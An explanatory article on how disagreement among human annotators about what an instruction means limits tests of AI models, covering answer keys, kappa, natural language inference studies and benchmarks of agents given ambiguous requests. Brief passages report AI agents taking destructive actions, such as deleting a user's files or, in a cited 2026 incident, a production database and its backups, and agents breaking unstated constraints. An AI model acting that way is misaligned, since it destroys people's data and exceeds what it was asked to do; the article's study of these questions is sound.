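# Human disagreement about what an instruction means, and how it limits tests of AI models

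## What does it take to score a model's reading of an instruction?

Language models are programs that produce text, and now also carry out tasks on a computer, in response to written requests. Developers advertise how well their models understand these requests, and outside researchers try to measure it. Measuring this requires comparing the model's behaviour with a correct reading, or interpretation, of the request. For many ordinary requests, people disagree about which reading is correct.

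Take "clean up the old files in this folder", typed to an AI agent (a language model with access to tools, here a file system). Careful people could take it in at least these ways:

- delete every file that nobody has changed for, say, a year;
- move those files to an archive and delete nothing;
- delete superseded versions only, so that the second draft of a letter goes once a third exists, however recent both are;
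- keep everything, but rename the old files and sort them into subfolders.

Each of these leaves smaller questions open, such as whether subfolders count and whether "delete" means moving files to the recycle bin or erasing them permanently. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, lists a similar example among its risks, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files.

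### The claim at stake

OpenAI announced *GPT-6 Astra* in September 2026 and described it as better than previous models at "making the right call" when instructions leave room for interpretation. The company says the model fills routine gaps from context and asks a question when the answer could change the outcome. The more general claim that larger models read instructions more sensibly is older. In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) reported something close to it for models with up to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, usually counted to measure its size), but they found that size helped only when combined with training on human feedback.

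The claim matters because people have long worried that a powerful AI would follow the letter of a request against its purpose. Programmers have wanted machines to do better for decades. The Symbolics Lisp Machine had a command called DWIM, for "Do What I Mean", which tried to guess what the user had intended by a faulty command. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* (2022) presents it as a small version of the modern problem. If models read requests more sensibly as they grow, there is less reason to worry, though a system could still work out what somebody meant and not act on it. But nobody can measure whether a model makes "the right call" until somebody has decided which call is right.

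### From an item to a score

A tester first writes an item, which consists of the instruction and anything else the model will see, such as a folder of twenty dated files. Annotators, people paid or recruited to label test items, then each pick a reading of the instruction from a list. Suppose that six of ten annotators choose deletion, three archiving and one sorting. The tester has to turn these labels into an answer key, the set of labels that count as correct. Testers commonly use the majority label, the one that most annotators chose, so the key for this item is "delete". The model then receives the instruction, and a program or a person checks its response against the key. A match scores 1 and a miss 0, and the model's accuracy is its average score over all items.

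Researchers usually call the aggregated labels a "gold standard". In *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021) object that using one assumes every item has a single correct answer, when many have more than one. In the example, the labels from four of the ten annotators don't count toward the score.

Some testers write the answer key themselves instead of using annotators. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 69 kinds of software maintenance task, such as deleting stale branches of a code repository. For each task, they specified one safe action and a set of objects that had to stay untouched, and a program scored each run by comparing the state of the system before and after. They prepared 32 versions of each instruction, ranging from fully explicit wording to phrases like "the old one" that fit several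 objects, and kept the safe action the same throughout. This scoring is reproducible, but it depends entirely on the designers' view of what the request was for. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may sometimes get no credit for a defensible alternative.

### Three meanings of "correct"

An answer key can record what the requester meant, what most readers take the words to mean, or what a reasonable reader should take them to mean. Testers do not always specify which of these the key records, and they hardly need to when the instructions are clear.

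In the folder example, the annotators' majority reading, the requester's intended reading and a reasonable reader's response can all differ. Suppose Ana, who typed the request, wanted last year's drafts moved to the archive because the folder had become slow to search. Her intended reading, what she meant by the instruction, is archiving, but six of the ten annotators chose deletion. A reasonable reader, who doesn't know what Ana meant but knows that people regret losing files, might do neither at once and send her a list of files with an offer to archive them. A model that deletes the files is right by the annotators' key, wrong by Ana's and, most people would think, reckless. A model that archives them without asking her scores 1 against Ana's key and 0 against the annotators'.

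*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores agents against what the requester meant. It has complete specifications for 48 computer tasks and six altered versions of each, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are ambiguous or missing. It scores every version against the original task, including rules that the altered request no longer states. When the constraints were ambiguous or missing, agents' completion rate was only 2.1 percentage points lower than with full information, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73 points. Although this fairly measures how far the results fell from what the requester wanted, it is a doubtful measure of how well the agents read their instructions, because an agent can fail by breaking a rule that the instructions left out.

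Developers' own rules rely on the idea of a reasonable reader. OpenAI instructs its models to assume, in general, that users have goals like those of "an average, reasonable human being". Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), calls for interpreting requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, while someone who wants an essay to flow better probably does not want its content rewritten. If a request is truly ambiguous, Anthropic wants the model to ask for clarification.

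"Average" and "reasonable" are different standards, though. A survey could establish what the average person would want, but deciding what is reasonable takes judgment, which can go against wording that everyone finds clear. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks an assistant to clean up an email account by unsubscribing from unread newsletters and "deleting old promotional emails". The approved reply offers to archive the emails instead, and to show the list of newsletters first. An assistant that simply starts deleting emails breaks the rules, even though the user told it to delete them.

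### Ambiguity, underspecification and task ambiguity

Wording is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct plausible readings. "Clean up" can mean getting rid of things or putting them in order. Grammar can also create ambiguity. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", in which "that can talk" could describe the bird or the cage.

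Now suppose Ana had written "archive the files that have not changed for a long time". Most of the ambiguity is gone, but the request is still underspecified, meaning that it leaves out something the agent needs to choose between acceptable ways of carrying it out. Here, the missing detail is how long a file must have gone unchanged. A tester can score an ambiguous phrase by listing its readings and having annotators choose one, but a missing cutoff has no such list. Two annotators who pick eighteen months and two years may understand the sentence in the same way.

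Researchers use "underspecified" and "ambiguous" in different ways. Huang and colleagues treat underspecification as the wider category and divide it into ambiguous and missing information. In one of their tasks, the full request is to count the lines in a file. The ambiguous version is to produce a suitable summary, while the version with missing information identifies the file but doesn't indicate what to produce. Ji and colleagues define an underspecified instruction as one that lacks the context an agent needs to act with confidence. Their example "old one", which could refer to any of several candidates in view, would be ambiguous under Huang and colleagues' definition.

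Task ambiguity occurs when instructions and examples fit more than one task. If Ana shows the agent what she wants by archiving two files, and both happen to be PDFs from 2019, the agent cannot tell whether to go by age or by file type. Tamkin and colleagues built their test from sentences that are ambiguous in this way. "The duck is in the canyon" mentions both an animal and an outdoor place, so labeling it X fits a rule about either one until another example rules one out. They distinguish this from a clear task with an ambiguous input, such as working out whose phone it is in "the nurse handed the doctor her phone", where the sentence does not contain the answer.

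### What sentence pairs have to do with instructions

Much of the evidence about disagreement over meaning comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of labelling a pair of sentences as entailment (one follows from the other), contradiction or neutral (neither). Jayaweera and Dorr (2025), in *From Disagreement to Understanding*, give the example of "John likes Mary" and "John doesn't know Mary". The standard label is contradiction, since people normally know those they like. But a reader who pictures John admiring a celebrity from afar could reasonably answer neutral.

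The label therefore reveals the reading, which is why a test about sentences is relevant to instructions. Whether "Ana wants the files deleted" follows from "Ana told the agent to clean up the old files" depends on how one reads "clean up". An agent has to decide this, in some form, before it acts on the files.

In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) ran the whole procedure on a large scale. Workers saw the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and wrote one caption that was definitely true of it, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For about a tenth of the resulting pairs, four more annotators each chose a label, in addition to the one from the caption's writer. A label that at least three of the five agreed on became the correct answer. About 2% of these pairs had no such label, and Bowman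 and colleagues left them out of their experiments. All five labels matched for 58.3% of the roughly 57,000 pairs.

In 6.8% of the pairs, the majority label differs from the label of the person who wrote the sentence. Because the author's label is one of the five, at least three of the other four annotators must have agreed on a different label. Some of these authors surely wrote carelessly, but in each case the author intended one relation, most readers saw another, and the answer key uses the readers' label.

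Bowman and colleagues also faced a problem that voting could not solve. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" contradict each other if they describe one event, but are neutral if they describe two. Always assuming one event would make a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment contradict one about somebody's lunch, while always assuming two would eliminate nearly all contradictions. They reduced the problem by making both sentences about the same photograph.

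The analogy with instructions is weak in places. Someone writing a caption has no purpose beyond producing it, but Ana has a reason for her request. An agent that guesses the reason can often work out what the wording means. It can also look inside the folder or ask her, and none of the three NLI labels corresponds to asking a question. Most importantly, misreading an instruction can destroy a company's data, while a wrong label only lowers a score. Ji and colleagues cite a 2026 incident at the firm PocketOS, in which an agent reportedly working on a test environment deleted the production database and its backups. An agent in that position has to consider how bad each mistake would be, as well as which reading is more likely.

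### Measuring agreement

Before relying on a key, a tester will want to know how far the annotators agree. The plain share of matching labels flatters them, because people who label at random also match some of the time, and often if one label is much commoner than the rest. The statistic kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each uses each label. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

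Ji and colleagues provide a table small enough to work through. They used a model judge, a language model in place of a human grader, to sort runs in which an agent had taken no action: it had asked a question, deferred (stopped after a plan or a trial run, say) or refused. A person labelled 100 of these cases blind and found seven unclear. These are the other 93:

| Model judge's label | Person: ask | Person: defer | Person: refuse | All cases |
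|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: ask | 45 | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Judge: defer | 0 | 26 | 2 | 28 |
| Judge: refuse | 6 | 0 | 14 | 20 |
| All cases | 51 | 26 | 16 | 93 |

The matches lie on the diagonal, so p_o = 85/93 = 0.914. To get chance agreement, we multiply the two totals for each label, add the products and divide by 93 squared, which gives (51×45 + 26×28 + 16×20) / 8649 = 0.387. Kappa is then (0.914 − 0.387) / (1 − 0.387) = 0.86, the figure Ji and colleagues report. Including the seven unclear cases, with "unclear" as a fourth label that the judge never used, lowers kappa to 0.77 over all 100 cases.

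For the five labels in their corpus, Bowman and colleagues used a version of kappa that handles more than two annotators. It was 0.70 overall and only 0.60 for the neutral label. Kappa compares annotators with one another, so they could all misunderstand Ana and still have a kappa of 1.

A tester can also keep the disagreement by recording the label distribution, which is the share of annotators who chose each label for an item. In one pair from the corpus, the first sentence is "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella" and the second is "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella". Three people answered neutral, one entailment and one contradiction, so the majority label is neutral and the label distribution is 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

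Basile and colleagues recommend comparing the distribution of annotators' labels with the probabilities that a model gives to those labels, for instance by cross-entropy. This is −Σ p ln q, where p is the share of annotators who chose a label and q is the model's probability for it, and lower scores are better. Suppose one model puts 0.98 on neutral and 0.01 on each of the other labels, while a second reproduces the annotators' shares. Both are correct when scored against the majority label, but the first has a cross-entropy of 1.85 and the second 0.95.

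A tester's choice among these should depend on whether each item has one true label. Chew and colleagues, who treat labelling as a form of measurement, describe two possibilities. If each item has one true label, which annotators report with some error, then pooling their answers should bring the tester closer to it, provided the errors are not all in the same direction. If the true label differs from one annotator to the next, the majority label is only the one most annotators chose.

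## Is disagreement between annotators just error?

Four of the ten annotators in the folder example disagreed with the answer key. The older view in machine learning is that those four were wrong. It assumes that each item has one true label, which a vote or an average over enough annotators will recover. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, call this the prevailing assumption in natural language inference (NLI), whether annotators choose labels or give ratings on a scale.

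Taking a majority vote reduces error when annotators make mistakes independently. If there are two possible labels and each annotator picks the true one 80% of the time, one annotator is wrong on 20% of the items, but the majority of five is wrong on only about 6%. In 1979 Dawid and Skene improved on the plain vote. Their method starts with provisional true labels, uses them to estimate how often each annotator confuses one label with another, recomputes the true labels with more weight on the reliable annotators, and repeats. Chew and colleagues note that later versions also estimate how difficult each item is.

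However, votes also converge when there is no single true label. Suppose that 60% of people read "clean up" as deletion, 40% read it as archiving, and nobody makes a mistake. Five annotators will produce a majority for deletion 68% of the time, and 101 annotators will do so about 98% of the time, so the result becomes more repeatable as the tester adds annotators. To tell this case from ordinary error, the tester has to look at how the answers are distributed.

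### Fifty raters for each pair

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took 100 sentence pairs from each of five NLI datasets, including Bowman and colleagues' corpus of photo captions. They did not select pairs for being contentious. Fifty workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, rated each pair with a slider. The left end (−50) meant that the second sentence was definitely false if the first was true, the middle (0) that it could be true but need not be, and the right end (50) that it was definitely true. Workers saw no numbers, and the researchers kept the instructions brief to learn what people infer without detailed guidance.

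Pavlick and Kwiatkowski dropped 14 of the 509 workers because their ratings correlated unusually poorly with other people's, and 37 because they had given too few usable ratings. That left 496 pairs with a mean of 39 ratings each. They then rescaled each worker's ratings within each batch of 20 pairs to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that they could compare people who move the slider a long way with people who barely move it.

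If disagreement is only noise, they reasoned, the ratings of a pair should form one bell curve centred on the true value. The curve may be wide if the pair is difficult. If the raters fall into camps, a mixture of several bell curves should describe the ratings better:

p(x) = w₁N(x; m₁, s₁) + w₂N(x; m₂, s₂) + …

Each N is a bell curve with centre m and standard deviation s, and the weights w, which add up to 1, are the shares of ratings that belong to each curve. The test went as follows:

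1. Set aside ten of the pair's ratings at random.
2. Fit a single bell curve to the remaining ratings, 29 on average.
3. Fit a mixture to the same ratings, letting the fitting procedure choose the number of curves, which may be one.
4. Compare how probable the two fitted models make the ten held-out ratings.

The held-out ratings matter because extra curves can always be adjusted to match the ratings used for fitting. A cluster that arose by chance will usually not reappear in the ten held-out ratings. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski averaged the comparison over ten random splits.

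In a hypothetical example, raters judge how likely it is that Ana wants her files deleted. Half of them cluster around +1 and half around −1, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each cluster. The best-fitting single normal curve peaks at 0, where nobody answered. Its probability density at +1 is 0.24, compared with about 1.00 for a mixture of two normal curves.

For most of the real pairs, the mixture had no advantage, so the raters shared a consensus. Where the two models differed, the mixture nearly always predicted the held-out ratings better. In about 20% of pairs, the mixture had a second curve with a weight above 0.2, and it rarely had a substantial third. In one of these pairs, raters split over whether "swatting" something has to be forceful, and in another over whether something must have happened if somebody "confessed that" it did.

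Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also divided the slider into thirds to convert the ratings into the usual three labels, then compared the new majority label with the original label in each dataset. The two matched on 79% of the pairs from the caption corpus, but on only 65% in the dataset with the lowest agreement of the five. Some of the mismatch must come from the conversion, since a rater who thinks a sentence is fairly likely can still give a rating in the neutral third.

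The researchers trained BERT, a language model, on each dataset, but its probabilities did not reproduce the human split either. Even on pairs where the model chose the majority label, their measure of mismatch averaged 0.37, compared with 0.03 for chance variation alone.

### Does context settle the disagreement?

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether people disagree about isolated sentences only because each person imagines a different setting. They took sentences from Wikipedia, replaced one word in each with a related word, such as its opposite or a more general term, and asked raters whether the new sentence followed from the original. Some raters saw only the two words, some saw the two sentences, and some saw the whole paragraph around the original sentence.

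| What raters saw | Variance of ratings | Gain from allowing several curves |
|---|---|---|
| Two words | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Two sentences | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| A paragraph and a sentence | 0.56 | 0.22 |

The last column shows how much the log likelihood of the held-out ratings improved, the more direct sign of separate camps. Both measures rose with context. For instance, raters mostly agreed that "boating" may or may not involve "picnicking". After reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, one group moved towards contradiction and a smaller one stayed near neutral. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggest that people share a default meaning for words without context, but reason differently when a paragraph gives them more to reason from.

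The researchers call the experiment exploratory and warn that a paragraph also takes more mental effort, which could make ratings more erratic without any difference in interpretation. They argue that random noise should widen the ratings without splitting them into groups. This explains the step from words to sentences, where the measure of splitting nearly doubled. But from sentences to paragraphs, the variance rose by 0.15 and the measure of splitting by a statistically insignificant 0.01, and tired raters would produce much the same result. The experiment doesn't support the idea that more context removes disagreement, but it is weak evidence that whole paragraphs split raters into more groups.

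### Could the slider produce the camps?

The test counts a departure from a single bell curve as evidence against a single truth, but ratings can depart from a bell curve even when nobody disagrees. Slider ratings are bounded, unlike a bell curve, and *Inflated Discrete Beta Regression Models for Likert and Discrete Rating Scale Outcomes* (2014) points out that ratings on bounded scales are often skewed and pile up at one end. Suppose everybody agrees that a sentence is definitely true, and most people push the slider all the way while others stop short by varying amounts. A mixture can fit a narrow curve to the pile and a wide one to the tail. It will then predict held-out ratings better than the single curve, because the pile and the tail recur in every sample. Rescaling each worker's ratings blurs this pattern without removing it.

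The middle of the slider raises a similar problem. *Extending Evidence Accumulation Models to Bounded Continuous Self-report Data* (2026) reports that a small but non-trivial group of participants produced clusters by anchoring on points such as "neutral". Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's instructions could have encouraged this, since one of their three examples showed the slider at the centre. Two raters may both think a sentence is probably true but not certain. One leaves the slider in the middle because the sentence need not be true, and the other moves it to 25 because it probably is. Their ratings then fall in different clusters even though they read the sentence the same way.

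Grove and White (2026) give more direct evidence in *Factivity, presupposition projection, and the role of discrete knowledge*. They illustrate the issue with the sentence "my uncle is running the race". Asked to rate the uncle's managerial skills from 1 to 10, people who picture him on the track might answer about 2, and people who think he is organising the event might answer about 8. The average, 5, describes neither group. Slips with the slider and a habit of avoiding its ends also affect the ratings, so Grove and White included both in the models they compared.

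Their data concern twenty verbs, including "discover" and "confess". Participants read questions such as "Did Amanda discover that Danny ate the last cupcake?" and rated whether the person asking was certain that Danny had eaten it. In one model, the reader on each occasion either takes it for granted that Danny ate the cupcake or does not. In the other, each verb raises the reader's confidence that he did by some degree. Both models convert the reader's belief into a slider position in the same way, and the code that Grove published in *Additional models* truncates the error at the ends of the scale, so a quirk of the slider should not favour either model much. The model with separate readings fitted better in all four datasets, three of which Grove and White collected themselves.

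*World knowledge*, also on Grove's website, reports the opposite result for plain judgments of how likely an event is, given some background fact. A graded model did far better there than one with two discrete states. So some spread in ratings reflects separate readings, and some reflects degrees of confidence. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's conclusion that camps exist is better supported than their figure of 20%. That figure could be too high for the reasons above, or too low because a small camp is hard to detect with 39 ratings.

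### Labels that annotators take back

Some disagreement is plainly error. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate error from legitimate variation. Four annotators trained in computational linguistics labelled 500 sentence pairs, giving a pair more than one label if they wished, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label. At least a month later, each annotator saw all the explanations for each pair, without names, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if everyone who had given it rejected their own explanation.

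One rejected label was for a pair of sentences about Jesuits in Asia. The annotator who wrote it explained that both sentences "suggest that the speaker does not understand", which has nothing to do with Jesuits. All four annotators, including that one, rejected the label.

Annotators rejected 11.4% of their own 1,933 explanations, which affected 188 of the 500 pairs. Chance-corrected agreement, on a scale like kappa's, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after the rejected labels were removed. But the average number of different labels per pair fell only from 1.76 to 1.50, so about two-thirds of the excess over one label per pair remained. These figures don't apply to NLI data in general, because the pairs came from ChaosNLI, a dataset built from items on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

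Annotators can take a label back without having made a mistake. In another pair, the first sentence says that a newspaper price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the second says that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose contradiction because the text says "5 or 6 cents, not $5", but later rejected this explanation after reading two colleagues' arguments that the highest price can't be inferred from a low one. One of those colleagues and the fourth annotator nevertheless accepted the explanation for contradiction. The method counts the original label as an error, though the annotator may just have been persuaded to change it. The method also misses any mistake that an annotator makes twice.

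Other annotators are not very good at identifying these errors either. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked all 878 combinations of pair and label by how many of the other annotators approved them. Of the 100 with the fewest approvals, the original annotators themselves judged 47 to be errors, compared with about 15 expected by chance. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, found 46 when it scored the explanations.

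Removing the rejected labels from the training data made models' predictions match the opinion of a large crowd less closely, though it should have improved the match if those labels were all mistakes. Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025), in *EVADE*, trained two small language models on the VariErr labels, once with the rejected labels and once without, and compared the predictions for other pairs with the label distributions of 100 crowdworkers. Without the rejected labels, the divergence between predicted and actual distributions, which is 0 for a perfect match, rose from 0.17 to 0.25 for both models. This does not show that the rejected labels were correct, because the crowd makes mistakes too. Zuo and colleagues also gave equal probability to every label left on a pair, so removing one made the training data more one-sided.

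Zuo and colleagues mainly proposed having language models write and check the explanations instead of people. At first, the models wrote explanations for close to all three labels on every pair. The models then scored the explanations and discarded the weak ones, and Zuo and colleagues used the scores to decide which human labels to remove. Small models trained on the remaining labels predicted the crowd's labels better by one measure, but in most set-ups they did not match the full distribution any better.

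### Do annotators agree with themselves?

Another way to find noise is to give people the same item twice, but researchers seldom do this. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with their own earlier labels. In their experiment, 16 crowdworkers labelled 50 items in each of four tasks, then labelled them again two weeks later. On the NLI task, workers matched their own earlier label 72.6% of the time and one another's 58.6% of the time.

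In the study by Abercrombie and colleagues, workers contradicted their own earlier answers 27.4% of the time and each other's answers 41.4% of the time. If workers differed only because each answered inconsistently, the two rates would be about the same. The 14-point gap therefore suggests lasting differences between people, though part of it may arise because some workers remembered their earlier answers. Workers still contradicted themselves about two-thirds as often as they contradicted each other, so individual inconsistency is also large. The researchers had chosen items with high disagreement, which probably makes both rates higher than usual.

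This inconsistency may not all be carelessness. Grove and White argue that a reader settles on one reading each time a sentence comes up, and can settle on the other the next time. A three-way label also turns a small change of mind near a boundary into a complete reversal. When annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) repeated their ratings of how similar two texts were on a five-point scale, they gave exactly the same rating in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the kind of similarity, and never changed a rating by more than one point. People can also be consistent in one part of a task and inconsistent in another. In Shvets's *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled each segment's function. Months later, the expert divided the texts in much the same places but gave the segments different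 labels.

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to explain why annotators disagree on an item by measuring how often they agree with themselves and with each other. Disagreement between people who each answer consistently would point to different perspectives, while low agreement on both measures would point to ambiguity, difficulty or poor work. To check this, two researchers sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward. The kappa between the two researchers was 0.47 for NLI and lower for the other three tasks, and the categories had no significant relation to the annotators' agreement scores. The scheme is plausible, but the experiment did not validate it.

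### What the questionnaire adds

The form that annotators fill in also affects their labels. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned people to five versions of a form for labelling hate speech and offensive language in tweets. The versions produced considerably different shares of both, and the random assignment makes it unlikely that differences between the groups explain this. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, reanalysed the 44,900 ratings, all of the same 3,000 tweets, and found that the share of tweets with each label varied between versions with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. If shifts in NLI labels are of a similar size, they will change the majority label mainly on items where the majority was already small.

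The form of an annotation task can also favour particular interpretations. For *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (2023), Pyatkin, Yung and colleagues collected labels for 1,200 links between pieces of text in two ways. People either inserted a connecting word, as in "John fell down because he tripped", or rephrased the link as a question and answer. Each method pushed people towards certain kinds of link. But *On Crowdsourcing Task Design for Discourse Relation Annotation* (2024) reports that some individual differences persisted across the methods. People who saw a wider range of meanings with one method also tended to do so with the other.

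### Telling a mistake from a different reading

Chew and colleagues reanalysed the VariErr labels to see which kind of disagreement dominated. When they counted a label as wrong if it differed from the consensus, the odds of an error were about nine times as high for ambiguous pairs as for other pairs, partly because they had used the pattern of labels to identify the ambiguous pairs. When they counted a label as wrong only if the annotator later rejected it, the odds were about a third lower for ambiguous pairs. Annotators were therefore more likely to stand by their labels on ambiguous pairs, which one would not expect if the disagreement came from careless mistakes.

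Chew and colleagues conclude that these data contain several consistent interpretations. The evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from four annotators and one task. Some pairs of annotators regularly accepted each other's labels, but Chew and colleagues acknowledge that two people can agree because they use the same shortcut, such as judging by how many words the sentences share.

A stable difference between annotators may come from how they choose labels rather than how they understand the sentence. *Natural Language Inference with Mixed Effects* (2020) reports that models predict labels better when they account for each annotator's general preference for certain answers. Also accounting for differences in how annotators respond to features of the sentences did not improve the predictions further. For example, an annotator who answers "entailment" only when nearly certain will disagree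 with a less strict one on many sentence pairs that both understand in the same way.

The three annotators who chose archiving in the folder example should therefore be able to do more than repeat their choice. They should be able to give a reason that depends on the request, such as that "clean up" does not imply destroying anything, and others should accept it as a reason for archiving even if they prefer deletion. They should still hold to their choice weeks later, before seeing anyone else's answer. A fresh group of annotators should contain a similar share of archivers, and most of that share should remain when the form is changed. Someone who clicked the wrong option will not be able to give such a reason. Someone who thinks that "archive" means "delete" could repeat the label for years, but their explanation would reveal the mistake.

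Pavlick and Kwiatkowski checked whether the split appeared again among other raters but did not ask for reasons, so a misunderstanding that many people share would pass their test. Weber-Genzel and colleagues asked for reasons, but they showed annotators one another's explanations before the final judgment, so a defensible reading could disappear because its only supporter deferred to the others.

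## Do people disagree because the wording has several readings?

Suppose the three annotators who chose archiving pass all of these checks. They may understand "clean up" differently from the other seven, in which case the answer key depends on whom the tester recruits. Or all ten may recognise several readings, and each had to pick one from the list. The split then comes largely from the form allowing only one answer, and the tester could get more agreement by rewriting the instruction or asking for every reading.

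### Three sources of disagreement

Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, searched 510 sentence pairs for features that could make annotators disagree. Of these, 450 came from ChaosNLI, each labeled by 100 people. The other 60 had no majority label among five annotators. Jiang and de Marneffe found ten kinds of cause and grouped them into three classes.

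The first class is uncertainty about what a sentence means. In one pair, a speaker complains that a place, possibly a stadium, is too small and recalls about 40,000 people squeezing in. The second sentence is "It doesn't hold many people". Three of five annotators chose entailment and two chose contradiction, depending on whether they thought 40,000 was many.

In the second class, the task's instructions leave something unspecified. In one text, Jahangir's wife built something for her father, a Mughal Prime Minister, and annotators had to judge whether Jahangir was Mughal Prime Minister. The statement is false if both sentences refer to the same office-holder, but it could be true if the two men held the office at different times. Of 100 annotators, 45 chose neutral, 31 contradiction and 24 entailment. As with the boats that sank in two different oceans, people can understand both sentences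 and still not know what they are supposed to assume.

The third class consists of annotators' own habits and assumptions. Many people ignore a small addition to the second sentence. One text gives the share of a hospital company's beds that are empty. The second sentence repeats the figure but adds "said the report", although the text mentions no report, and 97 of 100 annotators chose entailment. But in another pair, the second sentence adds "all year round" to a statement about hiring windsurfing equipment, and only 7 chose entailment.

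Jiang and de Marneffe assigned 508 causes of disagreement to 450 pairs from ChaosNLI, since some pairs had several. Uncertainty about meaning accounts for 68% of the causes, gaps in the instructions for 20% and annotators' habits for 12%. The 68% is weaker evidence for blaming the wording than it looks, because almost half of it consists of inferences that are merely probable. In one of these pairs, a speaker calls something absurd and Sir James nods. Sixty-three annotators concluded that Sir James thinks it absurd, and 35 chose neutral. They presumably understood "nodded" in the same way and disagreed about how much a nod proves. Jiang and de Marneffe note that a single uncertain inference and a choice between two definite readings can produce the same label distribution.

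Agreement also does not prove that a sentence has only one reading. In 18% of the 124 ChaosNLI pairs that contained a word or phrase of uncertain meaning, at least 80 of 100 annotators chose the same label.

Jiang and de Marneffe inferred these causes from the sentences, without asking the annotators. In a follow-up, *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe had at least ten people label each of 122 pairs, including 110 of the earlier ones, and explain their choices. One of the researchers then sorted the pairs by the explanations. The result matched the earlier classification poorly, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.30. In 28 pairs, people had judged different parts of the second sentence. One such sentence said that George Stephanopoulos had a very large following among pundits because of his view on air strikes. Some people considered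 whether the following was large, and others whether his view on air strikes was the reason for it.

In 16 of the 122 pairs, people chose the same label for very different reasons. In one pair, the text was by someone sick of winter, and the second sentence was "I'm so sick of summer". One person chose contradiction because the text was about winter rather than summer, and another because someone who hates winter probably loves summer. Kappa can therefore be high even when people read the sentences differently.

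### What happens when the readings are spelled out

A more direct test is to show people an ambiguous sentence, then its readings one at a time. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, built a dataset, AmbiEnt, for this purpose. It contains 1,645 sentence pairs, 35.2% of them ambiguous. A pair counts as ambiguous only if its readings lead to different labels. Each reading comes with a disambiguation, which is a rewrite of the ambiguous sentence that allows only that reading.

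Liu and colleagues wrote 142 of the pairs themselves or took them from textbooks and older datasets. They produced the other 1,503 in several stages:

1. They took a pair on which two earlier annotators had disagreed, together with four pairs that a trained model represented in a similar way.
2. They gave these five pairs to InstructGPT, a language model, and asked for more pairs related in the same way.
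3. They kept a new pair if another model gave at least two labels a probability of 0.05 or more.
4. Two linguistics students, from a group of 37, independently chose every label that applied and wrote a disambiguation for each label if there were several.
5. One of the researchers merged the two students' work, revised it and sometimes added a reading that both had missed.

The students and researchers could discard poor or offensive pairs, and they discarded 1,113 of 2,616.

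In the experiment, nine workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk reviewed each ambiguous pair. They first chose a single label in the usual way. They then saw the ambiguous sentence alone, with three candidate interpretations, and marked each one as possible or not. Two candidates were the disambiguations, and the third was a distractor, a close but often slightly unfaithful paraphrase that Liu and colleagues made by machine-translating the sentence into Yoruba and back. Finally, workers labelled the pair again with each candidate in place of the ambiguous sentence.

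One pair consists of "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" and "The cat was not hit by a car". If the speaker is worried about a missing cat, the second sentence could still be true, so the label is neutral. If the speaker is breaking bad news, the second sentence is false, so the label is contradiction. Seven workers chose neutral and two chose contradiction. When "I'm afraid" was replaced with "I'm worried", all nine chose neutral, and when it was replaced with "I'm sorry to share that", all nine chose contradiction.

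The votes on three other pairs changed in a similar way:

| Ambiguous wording and second sentence | Votes on the original | Votes on the first reading | Votes on the second reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and Anna "are married"; they are not a couple | 5 neutral, 4 contradiction | Both have spouses: 7 neutral, 2 entailment | Married to each other: 9 contradiction |
| In March, a couple plan a wedding for "next December"; it will be next year | 3 entailment, 2 neutral, 4 contradiction | December of next year: 9 entailment | The coming December: 9 contradiction |
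| Many schools have banned a novel; it "has not been banned in many schools" | 4 neutral, 5 contradiction | Many schools have not banned it: 9 neutral | It is false that many have: 9 contradiction |

Agreement (kappa) on the ambiguous pairs was 0.12 for the original sentences and 0.67 for the rewritten ones, close to the 0.70 that Bowman and colleagues found for ordinary pairs in their caption corpus. On average, 93.7% of workers accepted every true reading of a sentence.

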